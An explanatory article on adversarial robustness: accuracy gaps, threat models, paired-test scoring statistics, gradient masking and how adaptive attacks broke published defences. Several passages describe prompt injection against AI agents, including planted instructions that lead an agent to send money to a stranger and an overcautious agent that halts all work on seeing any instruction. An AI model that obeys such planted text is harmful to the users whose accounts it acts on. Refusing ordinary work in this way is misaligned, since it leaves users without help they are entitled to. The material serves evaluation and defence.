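# What the Gap Between Clean and Adversarial Accuracy Says About a Deployed Model's Reliability

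## What is the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy, and what is reliability?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories. Suppose engineers test one on 100 photographs and it gets 95 right. They then deliberately alter the same photographs, too slightly to change what a person would see in them, and the classifier gets 50 right. Its *clean accuracy*, the share of unaltered items it gets right, is 95%. Its *accuracy under attack*, the share of the same items it still gets right after an attacker has altered them, is 50%. (Many papers call this robust accuracy.) The *accuracy gap* is the difference, here 45 percentage points, and people often read it as a sign of how far they can trust the model in use.

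The figures are invented, but real ones are similar. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, 2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories, to withstand attack. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered test images correctly and 45.8% under their strongest attack, a gap of 41.5 points. As far as they knew, nobody had done better on those images against such a broad set of attacks.

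### What the attacker may do

A *perturbation* is a change to an input that is meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. If an attacker could paint a dog over a cat, "dog" would be the right answer and the test would measure nothing. Testers therefore set a *perturbation budget*, the largest change they allow. For images, it is usually a cap on how much any one pixel may change; Mądry and colleagues allowed 8 steps on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255. The cap is only a proxy for whether a person would still see the same thing, and a poorly chosen cap can allow changes that hide the object. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy under a budget large enough to turn every image a uniform grey. No classifier can identify an object in a uniformly grey image, so the attack used in that test must have been weak.

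The budget is part of the *threat model*, which states what the attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. Attackers' goals vary, and some matter more to a model's owners than others. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a malware detector, whose owners may care a great deal about malicious programs that pass as harmless and hardly at all about harmless programs that are flagged as malicious.

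*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know about the model. *White-box* attackers know everything about it, *black-box* attackers can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, and *gray-box* attackers fall in between. A white-box attacker can calculate how the model's output would respond to a change in each pixel. A black-box attacker has to work this out by trial and error, which is slower but quite feasible, since recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Black-box attackers can also build a substitute model and attack that, because the altered images often fool the target model too.

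The accuracy gap can depend heavily on how much the attacker knows about the network. Mądry and colleagues ran the same seven-step attack, with the same budget, against a network with 87.3% clean accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when the attack had full access to the network, to 64.2% when they prepared the altered images on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when they prepared them on a copy trained only on ordinary images. The gap is therefore 37.3, 23.1 or 1.3 points depending on the attacker, so a gap reported without its threat model is close to meaningless.

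### The worst change and a random change

A white-box attack searches for a permitted change to an image that makes the model misclassify it. The attacker calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would push the model further towards a mistake, then changes every pixel slightly in that direction. The attacker repeats this on the altered image, pulling back any pixel that has changed by more than the budget allows. The image counts as correct only if the model still classifies the altered version correctly. Longer searches lower accuracy further. On the CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% after a single large step, 50.0% after seven smaller steps and 45.8% after twenty. Nobody can try every permitted change, so a better search might reduce accuracy below the measured figure.

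Random noise is a far milder test than adversarial changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared the two on images of handwritten digits. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a typical size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a typical size of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable to a person, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

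In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple arithmetic explanation of why tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier. The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts each of *n* pixels by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, the total moves by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of the weights. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and if the weights are all equal in size, they typically move the total by only about ε × *m* × √*n*. For a digit image with 784 pixels, the attacker's shifts therefore move the total about 28 times as far as random ones, and this advantage grows with the number of pixels. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like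 one for the explanation to apply. A quick attack based on that assumption made one of their networks misread 89.4% of the altered digits.

Engineers who don't expect an attacker also have a reason to run such searches. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a search designed to cause failures may find it.

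The best-known defence is *adversarial training*, in which developers attack the model throughout its training and teach it the correct labels for the altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut the error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise left the rate at 86% or more. Adversarial training usually reduces clean accuracy. With Mądry and colleagues' design, an undefended model classified 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.3% for the defended one.

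That trade-off is one reason to report the two accuracies together. Another is that a bad model can have no gap. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong attack, some gave the same answer for every image. An attacker can't change such a model's answer, so its gap is zero, even though it is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common categories.

Researchers came to report clean and adversarial accuracy together as adversarial attacks developed. Vassilev and colleagues trace these attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004. Modern research began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and another group independently found a similar way to search for them. By 2017, Mądry and colleagues were listing accuracy on natural images at the top of their table of attack results, and in 2019 Carlini and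 colleagues included clean accuracy in their checklist for testing defences.

### Text and agents

Text can't be altered imperceptibly the way an image can, and changing one word can change the right answer. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) avoided this problem by leaving the question unchanged and adding a distracting sentence to the passage. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. When the attacker could also add ungrammatical strings of words, the average for four of the models fell to 7%.

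Many newer studies reword questions without searching for the worst wording. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports an average loss of 7.72 percentage points on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, after vocabulary changes that preserved meaning, and 1.64 points after changes to sentence structure. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and odd spacing lowered even the largest models' scores by several points. These changes are the textual equivalent of random noise, so the resulting drops don't measure the same thing as Jia and Liang's figures.

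A drop in accuracy can also be mistaken for an accuracy gap when the change alters the question itself. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) describes four chatbots that answered 88% to 96% of ordinary news questions correctly, but only 19% to 70% of questions with a false detail planted in them. That drop is useful to know about, but it is not an accuracy gap in the sense used here, because the planted detail adds a new task, spotting the falsehood.

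AI agents, which use tools such as e-mail or a bank account to carry out multi-step tasks, face a different kind of attacker. This attacker plants an instruction, such as an order to send money elsewhere, in a message or web page that the agent will read while it works. The attacker is limited much more by where an outsider can write than by the size of the change. *AgentDojo* (2024), a test environment for such agents, has two corresponding measures. "Benign utility" is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes. "Utility under attack" is the share of cases, each combining a user task with a planted instruction, in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing that the attacker wanted.

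Comparing the two runs takes some care, because a task that appears once in the clean run may appear many times in the attacked one. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of one defence, handles this by using the same schedule of pairs for both runs and deleting the planted instruction from the clean one.

### What engineers mean by reliability

*Reliability* is the probability that a system works without failure over a stated period or number of uses, under stated conditions. NIST, the US standards institute, uses a definition from an international standard, which describes reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time and under given conditions. A reliability figure is therefore stated per unit of use. For example, US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues,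 2026, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*).

Even clean accuracy falls short of this. A classifier that is right on 95% of images, with its errors scattered independently, has about a 36% chance of classifying twenty images without a mistake. If the errors cluster instead, say on photographs taken at night, the average is still 95%, but a daytime user may see no errors for months while a night watchman sees them every hour. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability, measured by qualities such as whether an agent succeeds consistently when it repeats a task.

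Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability makes sense only with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence gathered under those conditions. They also require a record of how much the system was used. Their example is a dataset of 479 times that self-driving cars from four companies dropped out of autonomous mode on Californian roads. Calculating a failure rate from these events also requires the number of miles driven.

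Specialists disagree about whether the stated conditions should include attacks. Pan and colleagues include the adversarial conditions that a system should expect. Rabanser and colleagues limit reliability to natural variation and accidental faults, and leave attacks out of their tests. Both positions are workable, but they can give the same system different reliability figures, so anyone who quotes a figure has to say which definition it uses.

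On either definition, reliability depends on which kinds of input arrive and how often each does (engineers call this the operational profile). Accuracy under attack depends on the most damaging input that an adversary's search could find for each test item. A museum that uses the opening example's classifier to catalogue its own photographs will probably never meet an altered one. If its photographs resemble the test set, it can expect about five errors in every hundred, whether accuracy under attack is 10% or 90%. If the classifier is used as a filter that people profit from fooling, it will receive altered images, though perhaps not the sort in the test. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020), which studied deployed systems with millions of users, concluded that most relevant attackers cannot make tiny changes to a model's input and are also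 free to make larger ones.

The two quantities are still related. Carlini and colleagues reason that if a powerful adversary tries hard to make a system fail and cannot, the system is unlikely to fail by chance. This is a good argument about a model that withstands the attack, but the classifier in the opening example did not. For 45 of its 100 photographs, a small change turns a right answer into a wrong one. Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs as low-probability pockets that random sampling hardly ever hits. That leaves open how often ordinary inputs or real attackers will land in one, and so how much the 45-point gap reveals about how often the classifier will fail in deployment.

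## How is a paired test on original and perturbed inputs designed and scored?

A paired test records whether the model was right on each item before and after the perturbation. The measured gap depends partly on the model and partly on the testers' decisions. The testers should make most of these decisions before the first run.

### Choosing the items and the changes

Testers need items whose answers they can mark right or wrong. Most studies of language models, the programs behind chatbots, take these items from benchmarks, which are public sets of test questions. *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) sampled 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) and MATH-Hard (harder mathematics).

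The choice of items affects the size of the gap. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, compared language models with cheaper-to-run versions of themselves, which takes the same arithmetic as comparing two versions of a question. They recommend removing items whose result is unlikely to change, because these cost money to run and don't help to detect a difference. Removing them is sensible if the only aim is to detect a change, but it inflates the gap. If a model loses a net 50 correct answers out of 1,000, the gap is 5 percentage points. If the testers first discard 500 items whose result never changes, the same loss produces a gap of 10 points.

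Testers also have to decide which part of the item to alter. In its published examples, *perturber* (2026), a software service that rewrites test questions, changes only the question, not the answer options. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* describes a test in which the options changed too. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the option "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", so part of the measured drop may come from the loss of a technical term.

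Studies check the altered items in different ways. Thakur and colleagues had one language model write the rewordings, a second discard any that would lead a reader to a different answer, and a third mark the results. They did not compare these judgments with human ones. When they gave the three jobs to other models, the average share of problems on which at least one rewording made the tested model fail fell from 45.9% to between 34.0% and 36.2%, though the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. *Brittlebench* used a language model as judge but also had three experts check samples of the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the altered question kept all the crucial information. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a test of agents that use software tools, a language model scores sampled pairs on a finer scale, from 1 (the intent is broken) to 5 (the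 intent and information are identical).

If the test includes an attacker, testers also have to set one or more perturbation budgets. *Evaluation Metrics*, part of the documentation for the HEART Library of attack-testing software, recommends measuring performance at different levels of attacker effort, such as the size of the perturbation or the number of queries to the model. Testing at a single budget gives only one gap, so testers need several budgets to see how quickly accuracy falls.

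### Running both versions

Only the perturbation should differ between the two runs, so the model version, the instructions around each question, the settings and the marking rules all have to stay the same. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* fixed the random seed and set the "temperature" to 0, which makes a model always output the most probable next piece of text.

The scoring rules have to cover unscorable answers. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, treats them as incorrect when it counts how many questions a change of method "broke" or "fixed". If testers left these questions out instead, a perturbation that led to rambling, unscorable answers would shrink the test set and might not lower the accuracy.

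Even at temperature 0, a model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler and colleagues attribute this to rounding errors in the computation, which depend on the hardware, the software and even which other requests the machine is processing at the time. They cite a study in which changes that should have made no difference moved the accuracy of reasoning models by up to 9%.

Some flips would occur without any perturbation because a model's answers can vary between runs. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, regardless of wording. If testers run the original and reworded versions once each, one answer will be right and the other wrong 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), even though the rewording has no effect. The simplest control is to run the original items twice and count the flips between those two runs.

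Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) propose a fuller method in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. They collect several answers to the original input and several to the perturbed one. They measure how similar in meaning the original answers are to each other and how similar they are to the perturbed answers. They then shuffle all the answers between the two groups many times and count how often shuffling alone produces a difference as large as the real one. If it rarely does, the perturbation probably had an effect. The method detects changed answers whether or not they are wrong, so a test of accuracy must also check whether each answer is correct.

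Repeating runs takes a lot of compute, and many studies skip it. *Brittlebench* ran each version once, so its estimate of how much results vary with wording also includes random variation, and the paper therefore describes it as an upper bound.

### Averages and worst cases

When each item has several variants, testers must decide how to combine the results. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, gives formulas for two methods. One averages success over all items and variants. The other counts an item as a success only if the agent succeeds on every variant. *Brittlebench* instead applies each type of change to the whole test, calculates a separate accuracy for each type, and reports the drop to the lowest.

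These methods can give very different results from the same answers. For example, a model might get 100 questions right in their original wording. Testers then reword each question in ten ways, and each way of rewording causes errors on a different five questions. Accuracy is 95% under every way of rewording, so the average and the worst case are both 95%. But 50 of the questions now have at least one wording that the model gets wrong, so accuracy is 50% if every variant has to be right. Testers who choose the method after seeing the results can therefore report a drop of either 5 points or 50.

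Item-by-item worst-case accuracy also falls as testers add variants. In Thakur and colleagues' data, one randomly chosen rewording exposed 30% of the problems that flipped under the full set, while five exposed 74% and ten exposed 93%. Some of that fall can be due to chance. A model with a 95% chance of answering each of twenty variants correctly, independently and regardless of the wording, would get all twenty right on only 36% of items. Testers should therefore report the number of variants with any worst-case figure.

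Whether to score by the worst case or the average depends on the use. An attacker who can try many versions needs only one that works, so the worst case matters. An ordinary user usually asks a question once, in one wording, so the average is closer to that user's experience.

### The four-cell table

Each item in a paired test falls into one of four cells: right both times, right then wrong, wrong then right, or wrong both times. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 items right before a perturbation and 850 after it. The table shows two ways this can happen, with R for right, W for wrong and N for the number of items.

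| | Formula | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | RR | 845 | 770 |
| Right, then wrong | RW | 55 | 130 |
| Wrong, then right | WR | 5 | 80 |
| Wrong, then wrong | WW | 95 | 20 |
| Clean accuracy | (RR + RW) / N | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Accuracy after perturbation | (RR + WR) / N | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Accuracy gap | (RW − WR) / N | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Ratio of the two accuracies | (RR + WR) / (RR + RW) | 0.944 | 0.944 |
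| Share of initially correct items lost | RW / (RR + RW) | 6.1% | 14.4% |
| Flips | RW + WR | 60 | 210 |

Items the model gets right both times count towards both accuracies, so they cancel out in the subtraction. The gap is therefore the number of losses minus the number of gains, divided by the number of items. On the same number of items, 55 losses and 5 gains give the same gap as 130 losses and 80 gains.

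In case A, the perturbation breaks a few answers and leaves the rest unchanged. In case B, the model gets 770 of the 900 initially correct items right again (86%), but also 80 of the 100 initially wrong ones (80%). Success on an original item therefore barely predicts success on its perturbed version. Neither the gap nor the ratio shows this difference, because both use only the two totals.

The ratio measures a drop relative to the starting accuracy. A fall from 90% to 85% leaves 94% of the original accuracy, while a fall from 10% to 5% leaves half, although both gaps are 5 points. Lassiter and Bent list ratios capped at 1, so an agent whose results improve under perturbation gets the same score as one whose results don't change.

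The *attack success rate* has no single formula. If it means the share of initially correct items that the attack turned wrong, it is 6.1% in case A and 14.4% in case B. If a study divides the number of those newly wrong items by all 1,000 items, the rates are 5.5% and 13.0%. If it counts every item that is wrong after the attack, including those that were already wrong, the rate is 15.0% in both cases.

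"Flip rate" is also ambiguous. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) count only changes from right to wrong and divide them by all pairs. They report a rate of 45.1% for one model, but its accuracy gap would be smaller if any wrong answers became right.

Papers also name these accuracies differently. HEART Library uses "robust" performance for the score on all items after an attack, and "adversarial" performance for the score on only the items the model got right before it. Many other papers use the two words interchangeably. In case A, robust accuracy is 85.0% and adversarial accuracy is 93.9%. HEART Library suggests that subtracting either one from clean accuracy indicates robustness, but clean and adversarial accuracy have different denominators. In case A, subtracting adversarial accuracy gives 90.0 − 93.9 = −3.9 points, which wrongly implies that the attack improved accuracy.

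### Why gains disappear in a worst-case test

An attacker who may change an image by up to eight brightness steps may also leave it unchanged. If the model gets the original image wrong, a strict worst-case test therefore records a failure without searching for a perturbation. This scoring rule makes the WR cell (wrong on the original, right on the perturbed image) zero, even if the model would have classified the altered image correctly.

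This simplifies the formulas. The gap is RW / N, which equals clean accuracy multiplied by the share of initially correct items lost. Thakur and colleagues' worst-case accuracy is similarly the accuracy on the original wording minus the share of all problems that the model solved in that wording but failed in at least one rewording. The language model Phi-4 solved 93.4% of the arithmetic problems as originally worded. It failed at least one rewording of problems it had solved, and these made up 55.2% of all the problems, which leaves a worst-case accuracy of 38.2%.

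This rule can widen a gap considerably. If testers scored case B that way, they would ignore its 80 gains, so accuracy after the perturbation would be 77% and the gap would be 13 points instead of 5. Case A's gap would grow only from 5.0 to 5.5 points. A worst-case gap can never be negative, so a gap above zero is unsurprising and is not evidence of a special weakness.

### How certain the drop is

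A different sample of 1,000 items would give a slightly different gap. The usual check on whether a drop could be a fluke of sampling is *McNemar's test*, which the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. If the perturbation is as likely to help as to harm, the flips should split about evenly between losses and gains, like tosses of a fair coin. Items that don't flip carry no information about the direction of the change, so the test ignores them. Its statistic is

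(RW − WR)² / (RW + WR).

Case A gives 50² / 60 = 41.7 and case B gives 50² / 210 = 11.9. If the perturbation had no net effect, a value above 3.84 would occur about 5% of the time, and a value above 11.9 less than once in a thousand tests. Both drops are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. When there are few flips, researchers use an exact version of the test that calculates the coin-toss probability directly.

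The statistic measures how strong the evidence for a drop is, not how bad the drop is. Case A has the higher value because its flips are more one-sided, although case B has more than twice as many losses.

The *standard error* shows how precisely a test has measured the gap. To calculate it, give each item a score of 1 if the model lost it, −1 if the model gained it, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gap, and its standard error is

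√( [ (RW + WR) / N − gap² ] / N ).

The standard error is √( [0.060 − 0.0025] / 1,000 ), or about 0.8 points, in case A and about 1.4 points in case B. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it runs from roughly 3.5 to 6.5 points in case A and from 2.2 to 7.8 in case B.

Some researchers instead treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of items, which can lead them to dismiss a real drop as noise. Doing so gives a standard error of about 1.5 points in both cases. That is almost double the correct figure for case A, but close to the correct figure for case B, where the two results for an item are nearly unrelated. In an example that Kübler and colleagues describe as typical of their own comparisons, with an accuracy of 50% and flips on 10% of items, ignoring the pairing overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2.

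Pairing also reduces the number of items a test needs. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that the paired formula lowered this number by a median factor of 2.15 across 40 comparisons between language models on shared questions. By the same formula, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap would take about 180 items if the flips looked like case A and about 650 if they looked like case B.

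These calculations assume that the items are independent. Twenty rewordings of one problem are not independent, so Thakur and colleagues calculate their margins of error by resampling whole problems, each with all its rewordings. Running many tests can also produce false positives. *A, B, C, or Stable?* includes 36 comparisons for each benchmark, and about two would look significant by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold, so the study applies a standard correction.

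McNemar's test can also miss a large effect. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of how to audit medical AI agents for bias, points out that a test of direction misses opposite changes that cancel out, while a count of flips discards their direction. Both problems appear in real data. In *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026) asked four models to interpret breast X-rays and then altered the questions. When they reworded the question about a standard assessment scale, InternVL3-8B lost 88 correct answers and gained 89, so its accuracy barely changed. When they shuffled the options of a question about breast density and added filler options, it lost 813 and gained 763. These 1,576 flips produced a net drop of only 1.0 points, which was not statistically significant.

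The four-cell table doesn't show when a model switches from one wrong answer to another. Another of their models, Qwen2-VL-7B, changed its answer to 99% of the assessment questions after the options changed, but its accuracy only fell from 2.4% to 1.6% because most of its answers were wrong both times. None of the four models beat the 59.4% they would have scored on those questions by always choosing the most common category, so the flips partly reflect guessing. Still, reporting only the change in accuracy would have hidden them.

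### What rewording studies found in 2026

Several studies from 2026 apply this design to language models. They count the drop in different ways, and the results vary enormously.

| Study | Models and items | What counts as the drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Meaning, Different Scores* | 23 models, MMLU | Net change after one rewording per item | 7.72 points for vocabulary, 1.64 for sentence structure |
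| *Brittlebench* | 8 models, six multiple-choice benchmarks | Fall to the lowest-scoring change in each group | From about 0 to 21.6 points |
| Han and colleagues | 3 models, 677 arithmetic problems | Losses only, after one rewording per item | 28.8% to 45.1% of problems |
| Thakur and colleagues | 8 models, three benchmarks of 500 problems | Losses under the worst of about 20 rewordings per item | 45.9 points on average |

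Much of the difference between the top and bottom of the table comes from the scoring. Individually, Thakur and colleagues' rewordings did less damage than the worst-case figure suggests. Models lost 11.7% of their correct answers with extra white space and 48.9% with the most harmful change, which split a problem into a series of smaller questions.

The results also depend on the type of change. Han and colleagues either swapped the names in a problem or rewrote its numbers, for example turning "$5" into "5 dollars". For the small open model Mistral-7B, new names broke 27.3% of the problems and rewritten numbers broke 63.1%. In *Brittlebench*, typos and similar changes to words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points and GPT-5's by 9.3, while paraphrases lowered them by 0.4 and 5.7. Newer models have since replaced both, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases sometimes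 raised other models' scores, possibly because a language model wrote the paraphrases and such text may be easier for other language models to process.

In *Brittlebench*, when Claude Opus 4.5 wrote out its reasoning step by step before answering, its performance drop under the most damaging changes to words shrank only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

Thakur and colleagues also counted gains, which are problems that a model failed in the original wording but solved in at least one other wording. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of the MATH-Hard problems in their original wording and gained a further 37.6%. They interpret such gains as abilities that the original wording had hidden. This interpretation is plausible for open questions like these, where a lucky guess is unlikely. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least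 once in twenty tries more than 99% of the time. Stronger models lost more than they gained, though a model that starts at 93% has little room to gain.

Rewording can also change which model ranks first. In *Brittlebench*, a single type of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, though one swap between two closely matched models is enough to count. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, shows how much the ranking changed. It was between 0.63 and 0.67 after adding quotation marks or line breaks around questions without worked examples, and between 0.87 and 0.91 after splitting words or putting spaces around punctuation.

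A large drop in accuracy can leave a ranking almost unchanged. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, vocabulary changes lowered nearly every model's MMLU score, but the order of the 23 models hardly moved (a correlation of 0.98 on a different scale) because most of them lost similar amounts. On SQuAD, a reading test, changes to sentence structure affected scores less but the order more, and one model rose from 14th place to 9th. Someone who only wants to pick the best model may be able to ignore a drop that all the candidates share, but the drop still matters for knowing how often the chosen model will be right.

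### How to score an agent under attack

An agent can fail its user without helping the attacker, or help the attacker while still completing the user's task. Clean and adversarial accuracy can't distinguish these outcomes, so tests of planted instructions usually report three numbers. The first is the agent's success rate without an attack. The second is its success rate under attack, excluding cases where it also did what the attacker wanted. The third is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal, which Lassiter and Bent list as AgentDojo's "targeted attack success rate".

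Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without an attack. With planted instructions, it completes 50 without doing anything for the attacker, completes another 10 but also carries out the attacker's instruction, carries out only the attacker's instruction in 15, and achieves neither goal in 25. Its success rate under attack is 50%, which is 30 points below its rate without an attack, and the attacker's success rate is 25%. The two rates under attack don't add up to 100% because the agent achieved neither goal in 25 cases.

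The gap alone can rank agents in the wrong order. A cautious agent might also complete 80 of the tasks when there is no attack, but stop work whenever it finds an instruction in a document. Under attack it completes nothing, so its gap is 80 points, yet the attacker never succeeds, though anyone who can plant an instruction can stop the agent from working. A second agent completes 70 tasks safely under attack and has a gap of only 10 points, but in 10 cases it obeys the attacker and sends money to a stranger. An owner needs all three numbers to decide which failure would do more harm.

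A different mix of tasks in the clean and attacked runs can create a gap by itself. Suppose a test has ten easy tasks, each paired with two planted instructions, and ten hard tasks, each paired with ten. An agent that completes 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones scores 70% if each task counts once. If each task-instruction pair counts once, the hard tasks make up 100 of the 120 cases, and the same agent scores 57%. A tester who used the first method for the clean run and the second for the attacked run would report a gap of 13 points even if the attacks had no effect. Using the same 120 cases for both runs prevents this.

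## What can make the measured drop too small or too large?

Testers can measure a model's clean accuracy directly, but to measure its accuracy under attack, they have to search for altered images that the model gets wrong. Any such image they find is a real failure, but if they find none, there may be none or the search may have been poor.

Accuracy under any attack that testers run is an upper bound on the model's true worst-case accuracy, because another attack may find more errors but can't undo those already found. If clean accuracy is 90% and an attack lowers it to 60%, the true gap on these items is at least 30 points. A better attack might lower accuracy to 40% or to 0%. The bound holds only if the altered items still have their original answers and the scoring is right. Otherwise the measured gap can be too large.

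*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its developers have to show that no attack can succeed. A few defences come with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the model's answer on some share of the items, which puts an upper limit on how far accuracy can drop. Most models have no such proof, so a small gap may only mean that the attack was weak.

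### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks on images rely on the *gradient*, a list of numbers that show how the model's output would change with a tiny change in each pixel. A defence causes *gradient masking* when it makes this list useless to an attacker without removing the model's errors.

Suppose, for example, that a program rounds every pixel to one of ten brightness levels before passing the image to the model. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push the pixel to the next level and cause a mistake. Randomness has a similar effect. If the program resizes each image at random, a gradient calculated for one size may be wrong for the next. Very long calculations can also mask the gradient, because the numbers shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

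Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference, ICLR, had accepted in 2018. All nine supposedly withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven turned out to depend on masked gradients. The researchers got around six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the perturbation budgets that the defences' own developers had set. They did it mainly by giving the attack a usable direction again, for instance by averaging the gradient over many random draws. Four of the results were:

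| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' own test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transforming images, for example by rebuilding them from clean patches | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which "cleans" images with a second model | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding (a form of rounding) with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

The classifier behind PixelDefend scored 95% on unaltered images. A better search for adversarial examples increased its measured gap from about 49 points to about 86, although the model hadn't changed.

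In the developers' own tests of thermometer encoding, accuracy was 80% when the attack had full access to the model, but 67% on images prepared to fool a different model. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the full-access attack must have been failing. The new attack also showed that the combined defence was weaker than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% accuracy at the same budget. The developers had trained the model on images from a weak attack, and it had not learned to withstand a stronger one.

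The two remaining defences, Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training and a related method, performed about as well as their developers had reported.

Researchers responded by testing defences with *adaptive attacks*, which they design or adjust for the specific defence. *Static attacks*, by contrast, are fixed in advance. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of new defences tested adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Using only well-known techniques, they circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined, almost all of which had already been tested adaptively, and found that most added no robustness.

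Many of the original tests reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others gave the attack the wrong goal, so even a perfect search would not have produced errors. Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result isn't a failure rate for defences in general. It does show that an attack described as "adaptive" may not have involved a thorough search.

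### What standard attack suites fixed

Developers who test their own defence must choose and tune the attacks, and they have little incentive to tune them well. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack, released in 2020, removed most of that choice. It runs four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients, and has no settings to adjust. An image counts as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

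The measured drop can be too small if a model is tested with only one attack. Suppose a model gets every unaltered image right, one attack fools it on 30% of the images, and another fools it on a different 30%. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but 40% if an image counts as wrong when either attack succeeds. In *AUTO-ART* (2026), a review of attack testing, Talluri reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 defended models and found lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

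Researchers have recently begun to test the attacks themselves. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) used a benchmark called AttackBench to run 102 attacks on nine image models, with the same computing allowance for each attack. Every attack gets an "optimality" score, which is 100% if it matches the best result from any of the attacks at every budget. One well-regarded attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues trace such differences to details like how often the attack restarts from a new point. A team that used the second library could report a small gap for a model with no real protection.

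That score compares attacks only with each other, so an attack could reach 100% and still fall short of the true worst case. The comparison still gives some idea of how much standard suites miss. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested new combinations of attacks on 13 defended models that weren't used to design them. With the usual cap on how much each pixel may change, AutoAttack was stronger by an average of 0.2 points. With a cap on the total change, which allows large changes to a few pixels, the new combination lowered accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. The largest difference was for a model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories, where accuracy was 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new combination.

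For models like these, a standard suite seems to miss a few points rather than tens. The estimate doesn't extend to defences that mask gradients, because Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks.

A suite also runs the same attacks whatever the defence. In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which always needed tuning by hand. Agents built on language models have started to change this. In a 2025 benchmark that Talluri describes, they tried to break defences by themselves, and the better of two models succeeded on 21% of the tasks that used real research code. Models have improved considerably since.

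### Static and adaptive attacks on agents

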